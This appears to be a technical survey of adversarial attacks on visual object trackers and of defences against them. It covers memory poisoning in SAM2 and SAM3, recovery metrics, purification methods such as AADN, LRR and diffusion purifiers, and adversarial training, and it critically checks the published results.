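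A stricter threshold blocks more bad crops, but it can also block the clean crop that would repair a contaminated template, because a tracker with a contaminated template may give even a correct box a low confidence score. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attacked MixFormer as released and did not compare it with a version that never updates, so their results do not show whether the confidence threshold protected it.

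ROMTrack carries information forward through variation tokens. At each layer $k$, it saves the template features that have interacted with the search region, called the hybrid template, and reuses them in the next frame:

$$vt_{k,t}=ht_{k,t-1}$$

ROMTrack's variation tokens hold only the previous frame's features, so the next frame overwrites them. But the hybrid template attends to both the search region and the old variation tokens, so an error can pass from a perturbed search region into the hybrid template and on to later frames. If a constant share $a$ of the error remained after each step, $a^n$ of it would remain after $n$ clean frames. After ten frames, this would be 35% for $a=0.9$ and 0.1% for $a=0.5$. The real share is unknown and need not be constant. ROMTrack's other copy of the template stays free of such errors but keeps any perturbation in the first frame.

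### Attacks on tracker memory

Memory-based trackers store features from several frames instead of updating a single template. SAM2 keeps the user's prompt from the first frame throughout the video and stores features from recent frames in a memory bank. For each new frame, an attention module combines these memories with the current image.

When a tracker draws on several stored frames, the clean ones can outweigh a single perturbed one. Zhou and colleagues perturbed one randomly chosen middle frame and found that SAM2 still segmented the object well. When they perturbed the earlier frames that fed the memory bank, SAM2 segmented the current frame noticeably worse. They showed this with example images and did not measure how many clean frames SAM2 needed to recover.

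They also described an "avalanche effect", in which adding a pattern to consecutive frames makes the current frame's features less and less similar to those of neighbouring frames and the first frame. The attack was still running in that test, so the growing damage does not show that the effect would last after the attack stopped. Gebremedhin and colleagues criticise the attack's temporal loss because it compares the image features of consecutive frames, not the history SAM2 has accumulated in memory.

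Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, attacked the stored memory directly. Their main target was SAM3, which, like its predecessor SAM2, keeps its first memory permanently. They observed that earlier attacks could make the first predicted mask empty but still leave traces of the object in memory. These traces remain because the tracker builds a memory from the mask's soft values before rounding them to "object" or "background". The traces may help the tracker find the object again.

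Their attack, AUV, uses one universal pattern and a loss based on three versions of the first memory. All three use the perturbed image. $\tilde{E}$ also uses the mask predicted under attack, $E$ uses the clean mask, and $E^{\emptyset}$ uses a blank mask. For a memory with $K$ values, the loss is

$$L_{\text{init}}=\frac{\|\tilde{E}-E^{\emptyset}\|^2}{K}+\exp\left(-\frac{10\,\|\tilde{E}-E\|^2}{K}\right)$$

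Lowering the first loss moves the stored memory towards what the tracker would store if there were no object, and away from what it would store for a correct mask. For later frames, a second loss measures how much the features vary across the image after the tracker has read from its memory. Reducing this variation flattens the peak that marks the object. Shen and colleagues first trained the pattern on opening frames alone, then with both losses together.

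The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 10 levels and lowered SAM3's score on the DAVIS17 videos from 92.2 to 8.4. This score averages the overlap of the masks and the accuracy of their outlines. The attack by Zhou and colleagues, retrained on SAM3 with the same data and pixel limit, lowered it only to 55.4. After separate training, the AUV method also lowered the scores of two other memory-based models, XMem from 86.2 to 24.0 and Cutie from 87.9 to 18.3.

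Shen and colleagues then varied which frames they perturbed, both in training and in testing. The table gives SAM3's score on DAVIS17.

| Frames perturbed in the test | Pattern trained on first frames | Pattern trained on later frames | Pattern trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 47.2 | 70.1 | 23.3 |
| Later only | 23.9 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| All | 26.2 | 28.9 | 8.4 |

The top row measures persistence, because every frame after the first is clean. The pattern trained on both kinds of frame still cut SAM3's score by about three quarters. Together with the first-frame attack on SAM2 by Gebremedhin and colleagues, this is strong evidence that a poisoned permanent memory can do lasting damage.

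The middle row shows that a clean first memory gives little protection while the attack continues. More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that also perturbing the first frame weakened the attack for patterns trained on only one kind of frame. The same happened on two other datasets. This supports the earlier suggestion about SAM2 that a pattern shared by the stored and current frames helps the tracker match them. Training on both kinds of frame largely removed this weakening.

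Simulating how the tracker's memory will develop also makes an attack stronger. The first-frame attack by Gebremedhin and colleagues was strongest, lowering SAM2's tracking quality to 0.076, when they also ran SAM2 through 20 frames of clean video while computing the perturbation. When they computed it from the first frame alone, tracking quality fell only to 0.131.

Attacks on multi-object trackers exploit memory in a similar way. *See No Evil* (2025) points out that if a tracker keeps a history of $T$ frames, one corrupted entry affects the next $T-1$ frames. The damage can last longer because results computed from that entry also enter the history. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* examined MeMOTR's long-term memory and found that the stored descriptions of different objects were distinct before an attack but all nearly equally similar after it. A single-object tracker has no other tracks to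 confuse with its target, but it could similarly lose the distinction between the target and a distractor.

Better memory management has helped only a little. Shen and colleagues randomly dropped between 25% and 75% of SAM2.1's recent memories at each frame. This raised the tracker's DAVIS17 score under AUV from 12.1 to between 15.8 and 18.2, far below its score of 89.0 without an attack. The method kept the first memory, so it could not remove damage stored there. SAM2Long, SAMURAI and DAM4SAM, which select or organise memories more carefully, scored between 15.8 and 20.7.

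Gebremedhin and colleagues borrowed another idea from SAM2Long, which was to give uncertain memories less influence. They multiplied each memory's key by a weight between 0.75 and 1.25, depending on the tracker's confidence when it stored the memory. They then recomputed their attack against the modified tracker. Quality rose from 0.420 to 0.476 when the attack covered the whole video, but only from 0.076 to 0.101 when it altered the first frame. The weighting never removes a memory, and it cannot help much if the tracker was confident when it stored a bad one.

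### How to measure recovery

Shen and colleagues introduced measures of an attack's timing, which an average score doesn't show. They count a frame as collapsed if the attack at least halves its score, and consider only frames that the tracker handles adequately without an attack. *Latency* is the position of the first collapsed frame as a share of those frames, and *coverage* is the share of them that collapse. On DAVIS17, AUV had a latency of 5.5% and a coverage of 89.2%, compared with 52.5% and 35.9% for the retrained attack by Zhou and colleagues.

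Another measure, *delayed coverage*, is the share of remaining frames that collapse when an attack begins mid-video. AUV collapsed 88.1% of them when it began at frame 20, after SAM3 had stored clean memories. Shen and colleagues also gave the tracker a correct mask at regular intervals, as a user might, and AUV remained stronger than the older attack at every interval. The perturbation continued throughout both tests, so neither measured recovery, which would require stopping the attack while the tracker keeps running.

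One such experiment would run a tracker on clean video for 100 frames, attack it for $m$ frames and then record the IoU for 300 more clean frames. A second copy would process the same video without an attack. When the attack stops, the researcher would save the attacked tracker's state and continue from it in four ways:

| Box | Template or memory | What recovery would show |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | Left as it is | The tracker can recover unaided |
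| Reset from the clean copy | Left as it is | Correcting the search region is enough |
| Left as it is | Reset from the clean copy | Correcting the template or memory is enough |
| Reset from the clean copy | Reset from the clean copy | The reset works, since tracking should match the clean copy |

The researcher would repeat all four runs with updating switched off in the same tracker, computing the attack separately for each version. Random noise of equal strength would serve as a control. Recovery could mean an IoU above 0.5 for ten frames in a row, and the main result would be the share of videos in which the tracker recovers within a given time. The researcher would exclude videos on which the clean copy also fails.

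It would help to report separately the cases where the object is still inside the search region when the attack stops, because a clean template cannot restore tracking if the object is outside that region. Varying $m$ would test the blending formula. Under that formula, a template with an update rate of 0.1 is 10% poisoned after one poisoned update, 41% after five and 88% after twenty.

VOT2018's restarts hide this evidence because they remove the displaced search region and the contaminated template together. A tracker that would have recovered after ten frames is given one failure, the same as a tracker that would never have recovered. Restarts also keep the accuracy score high. Under RTAA, DaSiamRPN's failure score rose fivefold but its accuracy fell only from 0.585 to 0.536, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the restarts. VOT2022 stops counting frames at the first failure, so it also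 misses later recoveries. One-pass evaluation does not reset the tracker, but a frame-by-frame record is needed in place of its average score to show when the object was lost and found again.

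## Defences that clean the input

Purification removes a perturbation before the tracker sees the image. If it succeeds, the tracker predicts a normal bounding box and stores clean data in its template or memory. Purification doesn't change the tracker's parameters, so one purifier can in principle serve several trackers.

A purifier has to cover both the template and the search region, because an attacker can corrupt either. At 30 frames per second, SiamRPN++ leaves about 20 milliseconds per frame for all other processing, including the purifier. The purifier also runs on clean video, since nobody knows which frames an attacker has altered, so it must not reduce accuracy much on clean frames. It also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or retrains using knowledge of the purifier.

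Papers often report the defended score as a share of the clean score, which looks high whenever the attack was weak. The share of the lost score that the defence recovers is more informative:

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{defended}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}$$

### RTAA's defence

Jia and colleagues published a defence together with the RTAA attack in 2020, and it is nearly the attack run backwards. RTAA changes each frame to raise a loss that compares the tracker's outputs with its last predicted box. The defence changes the frame to lower the same loss:

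1. Apply a fraction of the previous frame's correction to the new frame.
2. Label the candidates from the previous predicted box and make a false copy of the labels, as in the attack.
3. Compute the gradient $r$ of the loss and update the frame with $I_{m+1}=I_m-\mathrm{Trunc}(\beta r)$, where $\beta$ is a weight and Trunc caps the change to each pixel value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then run the tracker on the result.

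The new steps in one frame can change a pixel value by up to 5 levels, half the attack's limit.

The correction makes the tracker agree more with its previous box. Jia and colleagues describe this as estimating the unknown perturbation, but no step compares the frame with a clean one. The correction helps while the box is on the object. Once the box has slipped onto the background, the labels mark background as "target" and the object as "background", so the defence strengthens the error. It could also hold the tracker in the wrong place after the attack stops. Starting the defence from a displaced box on clean video would test this.

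The table gives expected average overlap (EAO) and the share of the loss that the defence recovered.

| Tracker and benchmark | No attack | Random noise | RTAA | RTAA with defence | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaSiamRPN, VOT2018 | 0.380 | 0.223 | 0.097 | 0.195 | 35% |
| DaSiamRPN, VOT2016 | 0.439 | 0.336 | 0.078 | 0.211 | 37% |
| RT-MDNet, VOT2018 | 0.176 | 0.137 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 34% |
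| RT-MDNet, VOT2016 | 0.370 | 0.235 | 0.128 | 0.225 | 40% |

In every row, the defended tracker under attack still did worse than an undefended tracker under random noise of the same strength. The defence had little effect on clean video. DaSiamRPN's EAO rose from 0.380 to 0.384 on VOT2018 and fell from 0.439 to 0.418 on VOT2016.

The 2020 paper also reports that the defence restored DaSiamRPN's success score on OTB100 to 0.721, but this figure is probably a precision score. It is higher than the tracker's clean success score of 0.655, and the same passage gives the clean "AUC" as 0.880, which is far too high for a success score and looks like precision at 20 pixels. RT-MDNet's results support this reading, since the 2020 paper gives 0.653 after defence and the 2024 journal version gives 0.420, with the same clean and attacked scores in both.

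In that version, Jia and colleagues tested five trackers:

| Tracker | OTB100, clean | OTB100, RTAA | OTB100, defended | Recovered, OTB100 | Recovered, VOT2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.038 | 0.413 | 57% | 38% |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 | 0.131 | 0.420 | 56% | 34% |
| DiMP | 0.686 | 0.064 | 0.397 | 54% | 35% |
| TransT | 0.689 | 0.164 | 0.384 | 42% | 16% |
| SiamCAR | 0.697 | 0.126 | 0.353 | 40% | 13% |

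The defence recovered more on OTB100, even though the tracker is not reset after a wrong box there. The defence runs from the second frame, so it may prevent or delay the first tracking error in many videos.

Gaussian blur, which is much simpler and needs no gradients, did almost as well as Jia and colleagues' defence, raising SiamRPN++'s score under RTAA to 0.340. Against other attacks on this tracker, their defence recovered 66% of the loss under SPARK but only about 20% under the IoU attack and cooling-shrinking. They also set its weights by hand for different trackers and attacks, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack.

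### AADN

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, trained a U-Net to clean each crop in one pass. Their method, AADN, has one network for the template and another for the search region, and a user can install either or both. They trained the networks in front of a frozen SiamRPN++. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 2.5 levels to a crop and pass it through the U-Net and the tracker.
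2. Measure how badly the tracker's classification and regression outputs fit the true box.
3. Change every pixel value by another 2.5 levels in the direction that makes the fit worse.
4. Pass the new crop through both networks and update the U-Net to improve the fit.

The gradient in step 3 passes through the U-Net, so the network trains against attacks tailored to its current state. However, these attacks take only one step and are much weaker than RTAA's, which take ten steps of one level each.

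Wu and colleagues tested AADN with three attacks: cooling-shrinking, the IoU attack and DFA, which makes the object's features resemble the background's. They first used each attack unchanged. For the adaptive tests, they retrained the cooling-shrinking and DFA generators on the combined U-Net and tracker, and let the IoU attack query that combination. The table shows SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100, which was 0.695 without an attack or defence.

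| Attack and perturbed crops | No defence | AADN, attack unchanged | AADN, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-shrinking, template | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Cooling-shrinking, search region | 0.349 | 0.561 | 0.461 |
| Cooling-shrinking, both | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.403 |
| DFA, search region | 0.336 | 0.560 | 0.486 |
| DFA, both | 0.355 | 0.555 | 0.424 |
| IoU attack, search region | 0.499 | 0.618 | 0.627 |

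Retraining reduced the share of the loss that AADN recovered under cooling-shrinking from 61% to 32% on the search region, and from 63% to 21% when the attack covered both crops. The template defence was much less affected, with recovery falling from 82% to 73%.

The defended tracker scored higher under the adaptive IoU attack than under the ordinary one, although an adaptive attacker has more information and should do more damage. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that AADN keeps the predicted box close to the object, so the attack's search often fails and it carries unsuccessful perturbations forward to later frames. Another possible reason is that the U-Net removes most random noise, so all the candidate perturbations produce nearly the same box and the attacker has little basis for choosing between them.

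In either case, the adaptive attack did less damage because its search failed, which is not evidence that AADN is a strong defence. An attacker who knows about AADN could still use the more damaging perturbations from the non-adaptive attack, so AADN's score under the IoU attack is at most 0.618, the lower of the two results.

The paper appears to have swapped some of its undefended VOT2018 results for the template and search region. It lists failure scores of 2.145 for cooling-shrinking on the template and 1.147 on the search region, but the attack's original results were 1.147 and 2.074, respectively. The accuracy figures are also swapped, but the EAO figures are not.

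The swap changes one of the paper's conclusions. The defended tracker had a failure score of 1.573 under the retrained search-region attack. Wu and colleagues compare this with 1.147 and conclude that AADN made the tracker lose its object more often, but the score is 27% lower when compared with 2.145. AADN still recovered little of the lost performance in this test, raising EAO only from 0.069 to 0.104.

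On clean video, applying AADN to the search region only lowered SiamRPN++'s success score from 0.695 to 0.640 on OTB100 and from 0.496 to 0.432 on LaSOT. It also lowered EAO on VOT2018 from 0.352 to 0.245. The template network did little harm, lowering OTB100 success to 0.672 and VOT2018 EAO to 0.343 and slightly raising the LaSOT score.

The loss on VOT2018 may be larger than 0.107. Jia and colleagues' 2024 tables list an EAO of 0.352 for the AlexNet version of SiamRPN++ and 0.415 for the ResNet-50 version, whose accuracy of 0.601 matches the one Wu and colleagues give. If the defended score of 0.245 comes from ResNet-50, the loss is 0.170. The defended tracker also had a higher EAO under the IoU attack (0.265) than on clean video (0.245), which again suggests that the paper mixed models or runs.

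Using AADN on both crops lowered the tracker's LaSOT score slightly less than using it on the search region alone (to 0.455 rather than 0.432). Wu and colleagues suggest that the U-Net's output does not look quite like a natural image, so the two crops match better if both have passed through it.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. If the defence adds $G$ to the score on attacked videos and takes $C$ from it on clean ones, it raises the average only when the share of attacked videos exceeds

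$$p=\frac{C}{C+G}$$

For the search-region network on OTB100, this is 21% with the original cooling-shrinking attack and 33% with the retrained one. Few users are attacked that often, but someone who fears a single disastrous failure might still accept the loss.

AADN easily meets the speed requirement. Cleaning both crops adds 5.4 milliseconds per frame, and the tracker still runs at 68 frames per second. AADN helps less on trackers it was not trained with. Under the IoU attack, it raised the success scores of SiamRPN, SiamMask and Ocean by only 0.019 to 0.027, compared with 0.119 for SiamRPN++.

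### Rebuilding the frame with help from language

A perturbation that disrupts one arrangement of pixels may not survive if a network redraws each pixel from its surroundings. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, used this idea and added information from earlier frames and from a text label. LRR stands for language-driven resamplable continuous representation. It predicts the colour at any point $p$, even one between pixels or frames, from nearby pixels $q$:

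$$\hat V(p)=\sum_{q}\omega_q\, f_\theta\big(z_q,\ \mathrm{dist}(p,q)\big)$$

Here $z_q$ describes the visual content at $q$, the small network $f_\theta$ turns $z_q$ into a colour, and $\omega_q$ is a weight. To save time, the method combines neighbours within each frame before combining the frames.

The method uses language to choose which points to sample. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, compares the template with a list of object categories and picks the closest. A second network uses that label and every pixel's features to predict a small shift for each point. The method then rebuilds the search region by sampling it at the shifted points. Chen and colleagues trained it on about 490,000 examples attacked with FGSM, using the clean frame as the correct answer.

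The LRR paper also compares LRR with several other defences on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. DISCO, a defence for image classifiers, redraws pixels from a single frame. DiffPure cleans the input with a diffusion model. The table gives each defence's precision on OTB100 and processing time per frame.

| Defence | Clean | RTAA | IoU attack | Cooling-shrinking | SPARK | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
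| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 | – |
| RTAA's defence | 72.0 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 31.6 | 60.6 | 215 ms |
| JPEG compression, 90% quality | 90.1 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 58.7 | 85.9 | not given |
| Shrinking to 60% and enlarging | 85.4 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 | not given |
| DISCO | 86.0 | 86.3 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 | not given |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 87.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 | not tested | 146 ms |
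| DiffPure, 50 steps | 88.2 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 | not tested | 3,391 ms |
| LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 39 ms |

LRR has the best score under every attack but loses 3.6 points on clean video. Resizing the image does nearly as well against cooling-shrinking and SPARK. Reducing the image to 30% of its size also raises precision under RTAA to 80.2, but lowers clean precision to 82.7. Resizing takes little computation, so any learned purifier should have to beat it.

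RTAA's defence did much worse in tests by Chen and colleagues than in those by its developers, Jia and colleagues. It helped against the RTAA attack but made the tracker less precise under the other three attacks and on clean video, where Jia and colleagues had reported small gains. Chen and colleagues used the released code, and its hand-set weights may not have suited their test conditions.

The attacks in this comparison were also weaker than in earlier work. RTAA left SiamRPN++ with a precision of 32.7, compared with 3.3 in Jia and colleagues' 2024 tests. Chen and colleagues also ran the targeted version of SPARK, which aims to steer the tracker rather than make it lose the object. LRR's near-complete recovery might not hold against RTAA at full strength.

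Most of the recovery comes from redrawing pixels from their neighbours. Removing the text label lowered precision under the four attacks by only 0.8 to 3.4 points. Earlier frames made a similar difference, as using five frames instead of one added 1.0 to 5.3 points when the redrawing network was used alone.

Recovery also varied with the tracker and the benchmark. On VOT2019, the IoU attack lowered the EAO of the MobileNetV2 version of SiamRPN++ from 0.267 on clean video to 0.125, and LRR raised it only to 0.166. On OTB100, LRR raised the precision of the transformer tracker ToMP-50 under RTAA from 61.8 to 90.0, which suggests that the method does not depend on a Siamese design.

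LRR falls short of two of the requirements. It redraws only the search region, so a poisoned template reaches the tracker unchanged and might also lead CLIP to choose the wrong category. It is also too slow for 30 frames per second. LRR takes 39 milliseconds per frame and the tracker takes 16, which allows about 18 frames per second if they run one after the other. Chen and colleagues suggest skipping a quarter of the frames when the box has barely moved, but an attacker who knew the rule could target the skipped frames.

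### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, uses this ability to clean them. It first adds noise to the attacked image $x'$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ increases. The model then removes the noise and redraws what the noise has hidden. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, for example, a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks slightly to 7.6, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels. The perturbation becomes hard to recover, but so do fine details of the object, which a tracker may need to tell it from a distractor.

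Speed is the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues report that DiffPure usually takes about 26 seconds to process a 256 by 256 pixel image. Using fewer steps shortens this, but even one step took 146 milliseconds in their tests, more than four times the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

Their results also cast doubt on how much the diffusion contributed. Precision was almost the same with 1 diffusion step as with 50. In a standard noise schedule, the first step adds noise of about one level, too little to hide a perturbation of 10 levels. Resizing the crop for the diffusion model may have blurred the perturbation instead. Shrinking an image to 90% of its size and enlarging it again gave 49.3 under RTAA, close to DiffPure's 52.3.

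Faster versions of diffusion purification, built for other tasks, are still too slow for real-time tracking. *DBLP* (2025) shortens the process to 0.2 seconds per image, which it describes as feasible for real-time use, but that is only five frames per second. *VideoPure* (2025), a defence for systems that classify whole video clips, took 8.5 seconds in its timing test, compared with 37.8 seconds for a standard form of DiffPure. A shortened DiffPure took 3.0 seconds, but its average defence score fell from 70.6% to 49.8%, while VideoPure scored 82.3%.

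In *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built DiffDf, a diffusion purifier for trackers. They trained a U-Net on 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked crops from GOT-10k, using the cooling-shrinking and IoU attacks to make the attacked crops. Besides the usual noise-prediction loss, they used a pixel loss, a structural similarity (SSIM) loss, and a loss that compares the features of the cleaned and original crops.

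| SiamRPN++ under cooling-shrinking | OTB100 success, attacked | OTB100 success, with DiffDf | VOT2018 EAO, attacked | VOT2018 EAO, with DiffDf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.123 | 0.341 |
| Search region | 0.346 | 0.658 | 0.090 | 0.332 |
| Both | 0.322 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.305 |

Without an attack, the success score on OTB100 was 0.697 and the EAO on VOT2018 was 0.374. Under the search-region attack on OTB100, DiffDf recovered 89% of the loss and AADN recovered 61%. Under the template attack, the two defences reached the same success score. On VOT2018, Gaussian and median filters raised EAO under the template attack to only 0.195 and 0.182.

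These results show how well DiffDf removes an attack used in its training. Xu and colleagues report benchmark scores only for cooling-shrinking, and none for the defended tracker on clean video. DiffDf also raised the LaSOT success scores of DaSiamRPN from 0.400 to 0.451 and of DiMP from 0.492 to 0.541, but the transferred attack had done little damage to either tracker.

The printed losses do not fully explain why the method works. Xu and colleagues add noise to the attacked crop and train the network to predict that noise. A perfect prediction would give back

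$$\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}=x'$$

which is the attacked crop, perturbation included. The pixel loss has the same formula as the noise-prediction loss, so only the feature and SSIM losses refer to the clean crop. Yet without those two losses, DiffDf still raised EAO from 0.090 to 0.302, compared with 0.332 for the full version. Either the code uses a different pixel loss, or adding and removing noise does most of the cleaning by itself.

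DiffDf is fast enough for ordinary video. The tracker ran at 39.1 frames per second under attack and 34.0 with the defence added, so the defence adds about 4 milliseconds per frame. That is little time for repeated passes through a network of about 114 million parameters, so the method probably takes very few denoising steps.

*Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* cleans the tracker's features instead of the image. It adds reference features derived from a text description, meant to strengthen the cues that a perturbation leaves intact. This avoids redrawing the frame, but it requires access to the tracker's internal features, so a user cannot place it in front of just any tracker.

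### How to attack a purifier

Among the purifiers described here that were built for colour-video trackers, only AADN has results against an adaptive attack. Tests against ordinary attacks can be misleading, as Xie and colleagues showed when they designed umbrella patterns that PercepGuard, a defence that checks bounding boxes, almost always missed.

The adaptive attacker treats the purifier $D$ and the tracker $f$ as one network and looks for a perturbation that survives cleaning:

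$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f(z,\,D(x+\delta))\big)$$

An attacker should be able to run RTAA through LRR with few changes, because LRR's text label is fixed once the template is known and gradients can flow through the networks that redraw the frame. JPEG compression blocks gradients because it rounds numbers, but the attacker can compress the image normally and then compute gradients as if compression had left it unchanged. This is a simple form of BPDA, a technique that VideoPure's tests included.

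Diffusion adds fresh random noise on every run, so a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next. The attacker can average the gradient over several draws:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(z,\,D_{n_k}(x+\delta))\big)$$

where $n_k$ is the noise in draw $k$. A test that uses a single draw can make a random defence look stronger than it is.

RTAA's defence relies on the last predicted box, so an attacker could exploit it without a new gradient method. Applying a larger perturbation to one or two frames could displace the box, and the defence would then reinforce the error.

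Purification slows some adaptive attacks. Ten gradient steps through LRR would require at least ten forward passes, or about 390 milliseconds per frame, not counting the tracker or the backward passes. That is too slow for a live attack but not for one on recorded video. The retrained cooling-shrinking attack on AADN avoids this delay because its perturbation generator is retrained before the video starts and still needs only one pass per frame.

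## Adversarial training of trackers

Adversarial training trains the tracker on attacked inputs until it predicts the right box despite the attack. This changes the tracker's own parameters, whereas a purifier leaves the tracker itself as vulnerable as before. The trained tracker is the same size as the original, so the defence adds no processing time during the video. A purifier does add time, which can be a problem on a drone, where the tracker already runs slowly. *CMDN* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) placed a purifier in front of the drone tracker SiamAPN and slowed it from 65 to 27 frames per second.

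The training has a min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ \|\delta_x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\;x+\delta_x),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the tracker's parameters, $y$ for the true position and box, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_x$ for the perturbations of the template and search region. The inner part looks for the most harmful perturbation, and the outer part looks for parameters that keep the loss low even then. One training step works as follows:

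1. Take a template and a search region from the same video, with the true box.
2. Add a small random perturbation to one or both crops.
3. Run the current tracker, compute the gradient of its loss for every pixel value, and move each value in the direction that raises the loss. Clip the result to $\epsilon$ and repeat this $K$ times.
4. Run the tracker on the attacked pair and update $\theta$ to lower the loss.

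Each training step attacks the latest version of the tracker, so the attack changes as the tracker learns. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the tracker learns to resist only perturbations that $K$ gradient steps can find.

Each update takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes instead of one. With ten gradient steps, a two-day training run would take about three weeks. A single gradient step only doubles the time, but the tracker then trains on a weaker attack.

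### What differs from image classification

An attacker can corrupt a tracker's template, its search region or both, whereas a classifier has only one input. Attacks on both are not always harder to resist than attacks on one, because a pattern that appears in both can help the tracker match them, as happened with SAM3. So training has to include attacks on the template alone and on the search region alone.

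A tracker also outputs both classification scores and box regressions, so the training attack usually raises a sum of two losses, $L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda L_{\text{reg}}$. If the regression term dominates the gradient at most pixels, the attack barely changes the classification map, and few training examples produce false scores.

Adversarial training must be repeated for every new tracker and version, and someone who buys a drone with a closed tracker cannot retrain it at all. Jia, Li and colleagues, in *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, rejected adversarial training because of the computation it requires and because it could reduce accuracy on clean video. They instead trained a U-Net purifier and left the tracker frozen. They cite two earlier trackers as examples of adversarial training, but describe one as using adversarial learning to correct an imbalance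 between classes and the other as combining it with masked features for speed. Neither description mentions attacked images, so "adversarial learning" in a tracking paper does not necessarily mean training a tracker to resist attacks.

### Feature-regularised training

*Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training* (Wu, Yu and Liu, 2026) trains the tracking network itself, whereas AADN, from the same team, left the tracker frozen.

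They observed that the features of an attacked image separate from those of the clean image at several convolutional scales, and they added a loss that pulls the two together. A loss of this kind has the general form

$$L_{\text{feat}}=\sum_{l} D\big(\varphi_l(x+\delta),\,\varphi_l(x)\big)$$

where $\varphi_l$ gives the features at scale $l$ and $D$ measures the difference. Attacks on features raise the same quantity. According to the Chinese abstract by Wu and colleagues, the loss also guides the creation of the attacked training examples, so it appears to serve both sides of the min-max objective. The training framework takes account of the tracker's two input images.

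Aligning features avoids having to balance two outputs, because both depend on the same features. But a network could also lower the alignment loss by responding less to everything, including the details that distinguish the object from a distractor. The ordinary tracking loss has to prevent this, and the balance between the two losses affects accuracy on clean video.

Evidence from a related task suggests that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is hard to avoid. *FrameShield* (2025), a method for detecting unusual events in video, lost clean accuracy when trained adversarially. Training it with TRADES, a loss that combines accuracy on clean inputs with agreement between clean and attacked outputs, improved clean accuracy slightly but noticeably reduced robustness on every dataset.

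Wu and colleagues report the best performance among the compared defences under adaptive attack, with a limited loss of accuracy on clean video. Their abstract gives no scores and does not name the attacks or trackers, so the size of the gain and the loss is unclear from it. The defence has no separate purifier for an attacker to overlook, so an ordinary white-box attack on the retrained tracker is already adaptive.

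They also report that their defence transfers better between different kinds of tracker than existing defences do. A purifier transfers if it works in front of another tracker. For a retrained tracker, transfer could mean moving the hardened feature network into another tracker, or repeating the same training on that tracker. The second requires a full training run for each new tracker. They do not specify in the abstract which one they tested.

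### SFPT

*Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* describes SFPT, a defence for trackers that combine colour and thermal video. SFPT builds on DropTrack, a 12-layer transformer tracker. Training updates only small adapter layers added to the image encoder and new modules that use text to correct the image features, relying more on text when the features look disturbed. The box-predicting head, the text encoder and the model that writes scene descriptions stay frozen.

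The training attack starts from random noise of up to $\epsilon$ and takes one gradient-sign step of size $\epsilon$. The developers set $\epsilon$ to 1/255 and 4/255, or one and four pixel intensity levels. The printed algorithm has no clipping step, so the total change could reach $2\epsilon$. Its last formula also uses the initial noise as the network's input instead of the updated perturbation. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the step correctly, but code that followed the formula would train the network only on random noise.

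The table gives success scores at a nominal strength of 4/255. LasHeR and RGBT234 are sets of paired colour and thermal videos, and PGD is an iterative gradient attack.

| Attack | LasHeR, base tracker | LasHeR, SFPT | RGBT234, base tracker | RGBT234, SFPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | not reported | 59.2 | not reported |
| Gaussian noise | 44.1 | 55.0 | 54.1 | 62.4 |
| FGSM | 52.1 | 54.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 |
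| Cooling-shrinking | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| IoU attack | 29.5 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 51.9 |
| PGD | 21.3 | 30.2 | 35.0 | 43.6 |

*Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* claims performance comparable to clean video at both perturbation limits. At 4/255, the main results for perturbing both crops are identical to the Gaussian-noise results on all three datasets that the two tables share, so that part of the claim seems to describe random noise. Under PGD, SFPT recovered only 26% of the lost success on LasHeR, 36% on RGBT234 and 20% on GTOT. The paper does not state whether PGD's gradients passed through SFPT's new modules. If they did not, an adaptive attack might do more damage.

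The nominal strength is probably not comparable across tests. Gaussian noise hurt the base tracker more than FGSM did on both datasets, even though FGSM is designed to increase the model's error.

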